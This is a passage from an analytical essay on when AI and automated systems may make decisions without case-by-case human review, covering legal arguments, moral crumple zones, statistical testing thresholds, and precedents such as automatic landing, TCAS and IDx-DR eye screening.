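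Huq mainly argues against a right to a human decision, an idea found in EU data protection law. He concludes that such a right isn't justified in general by accuracy, the claimant's interests, the way the state reaches decisions, or wider effects on society. He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, this means a decision by a tool that doesn't rely on flawed training data and that meets the industry's usual performance standards, which is looser than calibration in the statistical sense. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

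Part of Huq's case is that human discretion can make a system worse. In 2005, the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

Huq also thinks appeals favour the wrong people. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who object to their children's low but correct grades and get them raised. Correcting one claimant's result may also leave the same problem in place for everyone else. If the system ignores a relevant medical condition, Huq would have the office add it for everybody.

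Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms can't yet handle, and that relying on quantifiable data can change the nature of the decision. They also acknowledge that people often review algorithms badly. Huq already excludes decisions with ethical components from those he would give to machines, which weakens their objection to his position.

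A better reply is that a right to a good system is of little use to someone who can't find out whether she has received one. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq answers that what matters is whether the system was flawed, not whether it made an error in Taylor's case. But Taylor's complaint is also evidence about the system, and an office that looked for patterns in its appeals might find faults that its original test missed. Huq accepts that individual reviews might help diagnose such problems.

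Another reply is moral and doesn't depend on finding faults. When the state uses its power against someone, it may owe her the chance to take part in the decision, even if nothing she says could change it. The legal scholar T.R.S. Allan ties the law's moral claim on citizens to its treating them as responsible equals. Huq doesn't find this compelling as a general matter, but admits he may not have a complete response to it.

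If Allan is right, the office should hear the claimant even though its system is better than its officials. That doesn't mean an official should review every decision, including those about the thousands of people who never asked to be heard. Huq was writing in 2020 about tools that mostly made predictions. Today's chatbots can respond to a claimant's reasons, which weakens the objection that a machine can't take them into account, but the claimant still wouldn't have been heard by a person.

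### Who owns a treatment decision

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman defend a lasting role for doctors without claiming that doctors are more accurate than AI. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes their commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing from written cases. But they argue that there is no single correct answer about what to do next, because that depends on which risks a particular patient should accept.

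Guidelines and trials reflect the patients researchers studied. A particular patient may have several other illnesses, or care more about staying at home than about the extra months of life a trial measured. Parsons and Rodman think that departing from the technically correct treatment is often good medicine, and that someone must answer for doing so. They call this accountability the clinician's enduring role and define it as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty".

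The argument about patients' goals exposes a weakness in many of the tests that AI does well on. A study that scores a system by how closely it follows guidelines may count a sensible departure from them as a mistake. But the argument doesn't show that a doctor has to make the choice, because the goals are the patient's and an AI could ask her about them too.

They also argue that a clinician who will have to answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". That may not improve care, since fear of blame could also lead a doctor to order unnecessary tests. A trial could measure whether having a stake leads to better care, so this part of the argument still depends on evidence about doctors' performance. Whatever that evidence shows, software can't bear the consequences of a bad decision. The company that sells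 it can pay compensation, but that isn't the same as having someone who knew the patient, made a choice with her and will explain it if it goes badly.

Parsons and Rodman add that this ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome, so the urgent-care doctor who signs prescriptions without reading them doesn't qualify. For a simple bladder infection, there may be little to weigh, and the clinic's medical director could answer for the software's results as a whole. A frail patient choosing between a risky operation and living with her symptoms has much more reason to want a doctor who thinks it through with her.

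### Reviewers who take the blame

Holding a reviewer responsible for something he couldn't prevent is unfair, and it can protect the people who could have prevented it. The researcher M.C. Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. Crootof and colleagues add that he shields the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

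They describe the collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with another vessel in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had proved error-prone, so the captain used it in manual mode, unaware that this removed some safeguards. Helmsmen could then transfer steering between stations without realising it, and the notice showing which station had control was in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

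In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber vehicle failed to classify a pedestrian correctly. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver bore some blame, but Uber had assigned the driver to monitor a system that rarely required intervention, a task people do badly.

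Htin also describes how social workers who use predictive algorithms get blamed for ignoring the data if they override the system and a tragedy follows, and for the discrimination if they follow a system that discriminates. A reviewer at the benefits office would have an even stronger incentive to agree with the machine, because he would have little defence if he wrongly overrode a system that tests had shown to be better than him. His safest course would be to approve every decision the system made, so the claimant would not get a real review.

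According to Crootof and colleagues, Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human oversight often legitimises faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing their faults. A government can point to the reviewer when it should be explaining why it uses the algorithm at all. Green proposes that institutions oversee such systems instead of relying on individual reviewers.

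Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody monitored. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Of the accusations that a person reviewed, 44% were wrong. After a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Review seems to have helped a great deal, though the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. But with 44% of reviewed accusations still wrong, adding a reviewer was far from enough to fix the process.

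Green's criticism applies less directly to the claimant's case, because the system that refused her has passed its test. A signature could still mislead her into thinking someone had considered her circumstances. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns that accountability can remain in name while officials lose the practical ability to exercise it. He wants agencies to test whether officials can still detect a system's failures after using it repeatedly.

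Elish and Green give good reasons to remove reviewers who cannot really review, but no reason to leave nobody responsible. The McCain case suggests that the people who chose and designed the navigation system should also have been held responsible for it, and MIDAS was at its worst when no person checked its accusations. Htin would put legal duties on the organisations that develop and deploy AI, including a duty to design oversight that people can carry out.

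### Where accuracy is enough

For some decisions, accuracy is almost the only reason for human review. Nobody's dignity depends on whether a person or a computer predicts which sewer needs maintenance. Crootof and colleagues note that an incoming missile is not entitled to a human decision about whether to shoot it down. A patient with a simple bladder infection probably cares mostly about getting the right drug quickly, as long as she can reach a doctor if it doesn't work.

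When a government office refuses someone a benefit under fixed rules, accuracy can be a good enough reason to let an AI system make the initial decision. The claimant should still get reasons she can check, a hearing if she wants one, and an official who is accountable for the system. The office can provide all of these without having anyone approve each decision. But if it drops the reviewers and never funds the hearings, she will be worse off in ways that its accuracy figures don't measure.

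Prior review is harder to give up when an appeal would come too late. An office can restore a benefit and pay the arrears, but nobody can reverse a drone strike, and returning a child months after wrongly taking her from her parents doesn't undo the harm. The case for a human decision-maker is also stronger when the decision is partly about values, as with a prison sentence, an exception to a deadline or a dangerous operation. Even an accurate prediction of whether a man will offend again doesn't determine how many years in prison he deserves. Crootof and colleagues suggest that dignity and the need for justification might be reasons to keep the judge central to sentencing, even if an algorithm could predict reoffending better.

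## How high a testing threshold would have to be and how it could be proved

Suppose a regulator accepts that accuracy matters most in treating simple bladder infections, and offers to let the urgent-care clinic drop the doctor's signature once the clinic proves that its software is good enough. The fourth premise of the argument against mandatory review is that a test can prove this in advance. Before the test, the regulator has to define "good enough" in numbers. Those numbers determine whether the clinic needs to test the software on a few thousand patients or on more than it will ever see.

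### What a threshold has to specify

A rule that the software must be "95% accurate" would leave most of the important questions open. This is what a complete threshold might look like for the clinic, with invented values:

| Part of the threshold | The clinic's version |
|---|---|
| Task | Choosing treatment for a suspected urinary infection |
| Operating conditions | Women aged 18 to 65 who are not pregnant and use the clinic's chat service in English |
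| Comparator | The clinic's own doctors, with their usual guidelines and colleagues |
| Margin of superiority | At most half as many wrong treatments as the doctors |
| Floor for each subgroup | No more wrong treatments than the doctors among patients with kidney infections, patients with diabetes or patients over 50 |
| Cap on catastrophic errors | Fewer than 1 patient in 10,000 gets a prescription that could kill or permanently injure her |
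| Confidence level | 95% for each of these claims |
| Version | Version 4.2, with a new test after any change that could alter its recommendations |

The software in the earlier invented comparison beat the average doctor working alone, but it would fail this test. It chose the wrong treatment for 67 of 1,000 patients, compared with 57 for the average doctor with guidelines and a colleague to call. It also got 40 of the 100 kidney infections wrong, while that doctor got 12 wrong.

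To show that its software makes half as many errors as its doctors, the clinic has to count the doctors' errors as carefully as the software's. Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, complains that organisations demand full transcripts and continuous monitoring from AI call-centre agents but rely mainly on occasional samples to judge the people who take the same calls.

### Better, or no worse

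Researchers use a *superiority* test to find out whether the system is better than the comparator, and a *non-inferiority* test to find out whether they can rule out that it is worse by more than a margin chosen beforehand. The Swedish breast-screening trial used a non-inferiority test with a margin of 20%.

Suppose a trial finds that the software makes 0.9 times as many errors as the doctors, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.15. With a 20% margin, the software is non-inferior, because the whole interval lies below 1.2. But the trial hasn't shown superiority, because the software might make 15% more errors than the doctors. The whole interval would have to lie below 1 to show superiority, and below 0.5 to meet the clinic's threshold.

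Non-inferiority is too weak a standard to support the argument against mandatory review, but it can be sensible when automation brings another benefit, such as the 44% fewer readings in the Swedish trial. A regulator that accepts it should say what patients get in return for the risk of slightly worse decisions.

### Why a fairly good system can be worse than a bad one

*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues for a threshold well above human level because people check a machine less carefully the more reliable it seems. If the system is nearly perfect, they have few errors to miss. A system is dangerous when it is good enough that people stop checking it but still fails often enough for this to matter.

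Better software could produce worse decisions, as in this invented example. A doctor working alone would be right for 92% of patients, and we assume for simplicity that he never overrides the software when it is right.

| Software's accuracy | Share of its errors the doctor catches | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 10% | 91% |
| 99% | None | 99% |

When the software's accuracy improves from 70% to 90%, accuracy after review falls below what the doctor would achieve alone. Training does little to prevent this, so Zerilli and colleagues recommend generally not using such tools for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions until they make considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert.

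Zerilli and colleagues make an exception for some tools that are plainly imperfect. A program that uses a large database to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend draws on information that a judge could not process alone. If the judge can see that the program makes mistakes, the judge will keep thinking, and the two may do better together. The researchers urge great caution even here, because the judge may stop thinking as the program improves.

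They prefer to divide a decision into parts. Software does the parts it can do almost perfectly, and people do the rest without checking the software's work. People might even be barred from changing its outputs. Where a person and a machine are about equally good at a task, they can hand it back and forth, which also helps the person stay in practice.

One example is New Zealand's public accident insurer, which receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. It planned to let software approve straightforward claims, such as a cut that needed stitches, and send everything else to staff. Because the software could not decline a claim, its worst mistake would be to pay someone who didn't qualify, so it didn't have to be as accurate as software that could also decline claims.

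A system can be better than humans without being near perfect, though Zerilli and colleagues tend to treat the two as the same standard. In one of their own examples, software predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75% of the time, compared with 60% for legal experts, but was still wrong in a quarter of cases. A threshold therefore needs to cap serious errors as well as require the system to outperform people by some margin.

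Their argument is also mainly about systems whose safety depends on an alert reviewer. If the clinic assumed from the start that nobody would catch the software's errors, software slightly better than its doctors would still be an improvement.

### How many cases a test needs

To meet its cap, the clinic must show that fewer than 1 patient in 10,000 gets a catastrophic prescription. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no such error in *n* patients would be (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>*n*</sup>. This is about 37% for 10,000 patients, 14% for 20,000 and 5% for 30,000. A clean record over 10,000 patients would therefore prove little. The clinic needs about 30,000 patients without a catastrophic error before it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below its cap.

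Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the number of error-free cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate. To show that the error rate is no higher than 1 in a million, the clinic would need about 3 million patients without an error.

A single catastrophic error raises the requirement from 30,000 patients to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. The clinic has to decide in advance how many patients it will test, because if it keeps adding patients until the result looks good, the true confidence level will be lower than the stated one.

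Software that only just meets the cap will almost certainly fail the test. Software with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 patients without a catastrophic error. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A developer therefore needs a system much safer than the cap, or a much larger test.

Comparing the software with doctors requires counting errors in two groups of patients. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the doctors' error rate and *p*<sub>2</sub> the software's. A standard formula for the number of patients in each group is:

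*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists.

| Doctors' error rate | Software's error rate | Patients in each group | Errors expected (doctors, software) |
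|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 47, 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 | 47, 24 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 470,000 | 47, 24 |

The last column shows why rarer errors require larger tests. Almost all of the test's information comes from the errors, and detecting a halving of the error rate takes about 70 of them. When errors are ten times as rare, the clinic has to treat ten times as many patients to see 70.

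The required number also depends on what the clinic has to prove and on how good its software really is. These are the approximate numbers when doctors are wrong 1% of the time:

| What the test has to show | Software's true error rate | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.2 percentage points worse than doctors | 1% | 39,000 |
| At most 0.2 percentage points worse than doctors | 0.5% | 2,400 |
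| Better than doctors | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| At most half the doctors' error rate | 0.4% | 51,000 |
| At most half the doctors' error rate | 0.2% | 4,000 |

A small non-inferiority test is enough only if the software is actually better than the doctors. Similarly, a small test can show that software meets a demanding threshold only if the software exceeds it comfortably. Both kinds of test have to be large mainly when the software's true performance is close to the pass mark.

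Floors for subgroups require even larger tests, because the tests have to include enough errors from each subgroup. They also give a good system more ways to fail. If the threshold has ten floors and the software has an 80% chance of passing each, its chance of passing all ten is about 11%, assuming the results are independent. A regulator that wants many floors has to pay for larger tests or accept that it will reject most of the systems that deserve to pass.

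Software can work through 30,000 old cases quickly, but experts have to establish the right answer for each one. If they are wrong about 1 case in 1,000, perfect software will appear to make about 30 errors. The clinic would have to investigate every apparent catastrophe, and it could still miss cases where the experts and the software made the same mistake.

### Cars

The same arithmetic makes self-driving cars much harder to test, because fatal crashes are so rare. In 2013, human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of the American research institute RAND, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they match or beat that record. It assumed a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

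| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers', with 80% power | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from applying the rule of three to a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the cars were only 5% safer, the test would take 215 billion miles. If they halved the death rate, the formula used for the 215 billion figure gives roughly 1.1 billion miles.

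Even the large figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. A car that was safer than human drivers at the start of a ten-year test might not be safer by the end.

CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had driven 96 million miles with passengers, which it considers far too few to compare deaths. A fleet as deadly as the average human driver would have about a one in three chance of covering that distance without killing anyone. The same mileage can be enough to detect a large difference in injuries, which is useful evidence, but robotaxis could injure fewer people than human drivers do and still kill more.

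A contributor to a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts the arithmetic but asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But that many cars would probably already belong to customers, so the miles would provide evidence of safety only after release. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation and other kinds of test, along with pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

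### Extremely rare failures

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a car. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could know that software meets such a standard. They show that if a program has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, and the tester had no opinion about its reliability beforehand, the chance of its running for another *t* hours without failing is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t* + *t*<sub>0</sub>). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. To have an even chance of a billion more, the tester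 would need to have already observed a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

A tester who has other reasons to trust the program can start with more confidence in it, but the test then adds little. In one example, a tester wants an even chance that the program will run for a million hours without failing, but he can test it for only 1,000 hours. To reach that conclusion, he essentially has to believe it before the test starts.

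Littlewood and Strigini looked for those other reasons and found that each one helped less than people hoped. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, a tester who knew nothing about it beforehand can be only about 92% confident that it will succeed again. Two programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so having one check the other catches fewer errors than it would if they failed independently. The clinic would face this problem if it used a second AI to check the first. Two AIs that are each wrong for 1% of patients would both be wrong for only 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but there is little reason to expect that they are.

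Fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the frequent ones first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a threshold has to name the version tested. If the clinic changes its software to correct an error, it can't simply carry over the 30,000 clean cases from the old version.

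In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held eighteen years later. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but testers then had to worry whether the simulation was realistic and could recognise a failure. They denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Where proof isn't possible, they wanted society to decide openly how much risk to accept, without pretending that the technical evidence settles the question.

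A participant in the 2025 mailing-list discussion who had worked on the driving problem argues that it is more realistic to ask how much accident-free driving adds to engineers' existing confidence, because nobody would build a car without many other precautions. The clinic can take other precautions too. For example, a simple program can make some catastrophes nearly impossible by blocking any prescription for a drug on the patient's allergy list. Engineers can check such a program far more thoroughly than they can check an AI system, although it still depends on the list being right.

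### The cost of waiting

If proof takes years, people may die while a regulator waits for it. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises a study in which Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, estimated how many lives such a delay could lose with self-driving cars. In one scenario, cars 10% safer than the average driver went on sale in 2020, became about 90% safer by 2035 and saved 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators kept the cars off the market until 2040, when they were almost perfect. Buyers then adopted them faster, but the cars saved only 580,000 lives by 2070.

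Groves and Kalra tried 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all of them, and in the near term in most. An earlier RAND article, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), suggested that even cars slightly worse than human drivers might save lives overall if driving on public roads made them improve faster.

These results depend heavily on cars learning from use. A manufacturer can learn from a crash that something went wrong, but the clinic may never hear that a patient it treated wrongly ended up in a hospital across town, so its software could keep making the same mistake unless the clinic followed up its patients. Kalra also worries that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry, and thinks the right standard probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her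 husband had co-founded a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.

According to one of Kalra's studies, releasing cars that are 10% safer may save the most lives, but by the formula in her other study, with Paddock, showing that they are 10% safer would take about 51 billion miles of driving. She acknowledged to RAND that researchers still need a way to know when cars have reached a given level of safety.

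Adopting a medical AI system too early or too late can cause avoidable deaths. Suppose doctors in one country make a certain decision for 10 million patients a year, and their mistakes kill 1,000 of those patients. If an AI system replaced the doctors, its mistakes would kill 1,400 patients in the first year, 1,200 in the second, and then 900, 600, 300 and 100 in the years after that. The system improves whether or not anyone uses it.

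| When the regulator lets the system replace doctors | Deaths over six years |
|---|---|
| Never | 6,000 |
| Year 1, when it is 40% worse than doctors | 4,500 |
| Year 3, when it is 10% better | 3,900 |
| Year 4, when it is 40% better | 4,000 |
| Year 5, when it is 70% better | 4,400 |
| Year 6, when it is 90% better | 5,100 |

Admitting the system in the first year leads to 600 more deaths than the best choice, and waiting until it is 90% better leads to 1,200 more. But both figures depend on the system continuing to improve. If it stayed as it was in the first year, admitting it would lead to 8,400 deaths over six years, 2,400 more than keeping the doctors. The extra deaths would continue until somebody noticed and withdrew it.

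The regulator can't see the true rates in the table and has to rely on tests. To distinguish the year 3 system from the doctors with 80% power, it would need about 15 million patients in each group, more than the whole country treats in a year. It would need about 800,000 in each group for the year 4 system and 210,000 for the year 5 system. So a regulator that requires proof only that the system is better than doctors will end up waiting until it is considerably better. Waiting would mean 100 to 500 more deaths than approving the system in year 3, but it protects patients from a system that never improves.

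Requiring proof therefore already raises the threshold. A regulator needs a further reason to also require that the system be several times better than people.

### Reasons for a wide margin

One possible reason to set a high threshold is that the public wants it. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people how acceptable they found various levels of traffic risk from human-driven or self-driving cars. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), the respondents lived in the Chinese city of Tianjin and would accept self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Liu, Wang and Vincent found the same range in later research in China and South Korea.

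*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) examines the psychology behind such demands, including algorithm aversion and people's belief that they are better than average. People who think they drive unusually well may reasonably feel that a car safer than the average driver would still be less safe than driving themselves. They are often wrong about their driving, but because they are partly comparing the car with themselves, their demands do not necessarily mean that they hold machines to a higher standard than people.

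These surveys show what people say they would accept, which may not be the standard that saves the most lives. They still matter to a regulator, because a system can't save lives if the public rejects it. But proving a wide safety margin takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least four times as safe as human drivers, a developer would need about 1.1 billion miles without a death.

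Another possible reason is that a machine can repeat the same mistake everywhere. In a thought experiment in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, all American cars become autonomous overnight and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children killed on school crossings by cars speeding through red lights. Most people would find this intolerable despite the 30,000 lives saved.

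Yet this fleet is exactly four times as safe as human drivers, so it would meet the lower end of the margin that people asked for in the surveys, but it would fail a minimum safety level set for child pedestrians. When the worry is that errors will fall on one group, a minimum safety level for that group addresses it better than a wider overall margin.

A wide margin is more useful against sudden faults that affect everyone at once. A thousand doctors are unlikely to all get much worse on the same day, but one faulty update could make software worse everywhere it is used. Suppose a country's doctors write a million prescriptions a month and get 1% wrong, while software gets 0.5% wrong. Switching to the software would prevent 5,000 wrong prescriptions a month. If a faulty update then made the software wrong 20% of the time and nobody noticed for a month, it would write 200,000 wrong prescriptions,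 which would wipe out more than three years of benefit.

If such a faulty update had a 5% chance of occurring in any month, the software would do more harm than the doctors on average, despite its lower everyday error rate. Halving that everyday rate again would prevent about 2,400 wrong prescriptions a month. Catching the faulty update within a day instead of a month would prevent about 9,400 a month on average, so the regulator would gain more by requiring fast monitoring than by requiring the lower error rate.

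## Systems already approved to act without review of each decision

Aviation, medicine and road transport already use machines whose decisions take effect before anyone reviews them. Five cases show what regulators accepted as proof, how often they required the machines to outperform people, and what went wrong afterwards.

### Automatic landing

After the Second World War, fog often closed British airports, and a government research group, the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, developed a way to land without seeing the runway. Radio beams guide the aircraft down, and the autopilot raises the nose at a height measured by a radio altimeter. In June 1965 a Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight.

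The Air Registration Board, which certified British aircraft, based its safety target for automatic landing on the record of human pilots. Pilots had roughly one fatal accident per million landings, and the board required automatic landing to have no more than one per 10 million. Lloyd and Tye, two British airworthiness engineers, discuss the approach in their 1982 book *Systematic Safety*.

Nobody could make enough test landings to prove such a figure, so engineers measured how often the parts failed and calculated the rest. Suppose an autopilot has three channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 hours on average, and the critical part of the landing lasts 30 seconds. The chance that a given channel fails in that time is about 1 in 120,000. If the aircraft needs only two working channels to land safely, the chance that channel failures prevent a safe landing is about 1 in 5 billion. The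 calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, which is more plausible for failures caused by wear than for faults in three copies of the same software.

Certifiers also limit where the aircraft may touch down. Under the European rules, the chance of landing less than 60 metres past the start of the runway must be below 1 in 1,000,000 on average. The chance must still be below 1 in 100,000 when one condition, such as the wind, is at its worst permitted value. Manufacturers simulate many landings in different winds and check the simulation against real landings.

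The pilots still choose whether to use the system, and they monitor it. If part of it fails while the plane is high enough above the runway, they abandon the landing and climb away. Below a set height, the most reliable systems can complete the landing despite a single failure. In the thickest fog the rules allow, pilots may not see the runway before the wheels touch down, so they cannot judge the landing by eye, though they can still watch for faults.

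Automatic landing is now routine in fog, though pilots still land by hand most of the time. It depends on the airport as well as the aircraft, because the autopilot follows a radio beam that other aircraft can disturb. In 2011 the crew of a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 used automatic landing at Munich in weather that did not require it, when the airport was not keeping other aircraft clear of the beam. An aircraft taking off disturbed the beam, the autopilot followed the faulty signal, and the 777 veered off the runway, though nobody was hurt.

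### Collision avoidance

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that detects nearby aircraft by radio. If two equipped aircraft are about to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Air traffic controllers also keep aircraft apart, and until 2003 the international rules were unclear about whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller if their instructions conflicted.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The 757's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people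 on board the two aircraft died, many of them children.

In its 2004 report, Germany's air accident investigation bureau partly blamed the instructions from international bodies, national authorities and operators, which it found incomplete and partly contradictory. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. About 100 people were injured.

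In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, gave an aircraft's collision-avoidance system priority over air traffic controllers. Pilots must follow the system's instructions immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

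ICAO's technical standard for the system shows why partial obedience is dangerous. It sets the share of collisions that may remain, compared with having no such system:

| The other aircraft | Collisions that may remain |
|---|---|
| Has no collision avoidance system | 18% |
| Has one, and its crew responds | 4% |
| Has one, but its crew does not respond | 32% |

These are design limits that engineers check in simulated encounters, not measurements from real flights. They allow eight times as many collisions when the other crew ignores its instruction as when it follows it. Ignoring the instruction is also worse than having no system, because each system chooses its manoeuvre assuming that the other aircraft will cooperate.

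This is a strong precedent for restricting overrides, but part of the reason for it does not apply at the urgent-care clinic. A doctor who rejects a good prescription harms one patient and does not make the software's other prescriptions dangerous. The doctor can also usually take time to ask another question, while pilots have only seconds to act.

The software that was given priority had a flaw. It could reverse its instructions when one crew disobeyed, but it did not do so reliably when both aircraft were descending close together, as at Überlingen. Engineers corrected this in a later version, which European rules required on airliners by December 2015. On most aircraft, the software chooses the manoeuvre but a pilot still flies it.

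### Diabetic retinopathy screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and it can cause blindness. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but many people with diabetes miss their eye examinations. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that detects the disease in eye photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office. It outputs an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months, and no specialist has to look at the photographs first.

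The evidence came from a trial that Abràmoff and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after brief training. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin supplied the correct answers, using more detailed images than the software received. The researchers had set goals beforehand for *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, and *specificity*, the share of people without it whom the test clears.

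| | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Both results exceeded their goals, though the confidence interval for sensitivity includes values below the 85% goal. The software gave no result for about 4% of the patients whom the reading centre could grade. Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, but the company froze the software before the trial and did not supply the correct answers used to score it.

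These goals are far below a very high threshold. The software missed about one in eight people with the disease, and the trial did not compare it directly with eye specialists. Abràmoff and colleagues cited older studies in which specialists examining patients' eyes detected about a third to three-quarters of cases, judged by a similar standard. Without the software, many patients would have had no examination.

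A specialist sees everyone the software refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit. When the software misses the disease, nobody reviews the result, and the patient may go a year without treatment. This is one reason for the limits on its use. The FDA authorised it for adults 22 and over not previously diagnosed with retinopathy, and warned against using it for patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, and for pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress quickly. The software does not look for other eye diseases, so a patient with a clear result may still have one.

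A later randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024) tested whether autonomous screening reached more people. It enrolled 164 young people with diabetes, who were younger than the patients the FDA had authorised the software for. Everyone offered the AI examination completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way had an examination within six months. The trial does not show how much eyesight the screening saved.

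The FDA has since cleared two competing systems for diabetic retinopathy, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In Europe, ChestLink received approval in 2022 to report on chest X-rays by itself when it classifies them as normal with high confidence, leaving the rest to radiologists. DERM, a British system that assesses suspicious skin lesions, received European approval for autonomous use in 2025. Its decisions carry more risk than a referral because it can discharge a patient whose lesion it classifies as harmless.

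### Driverless cars

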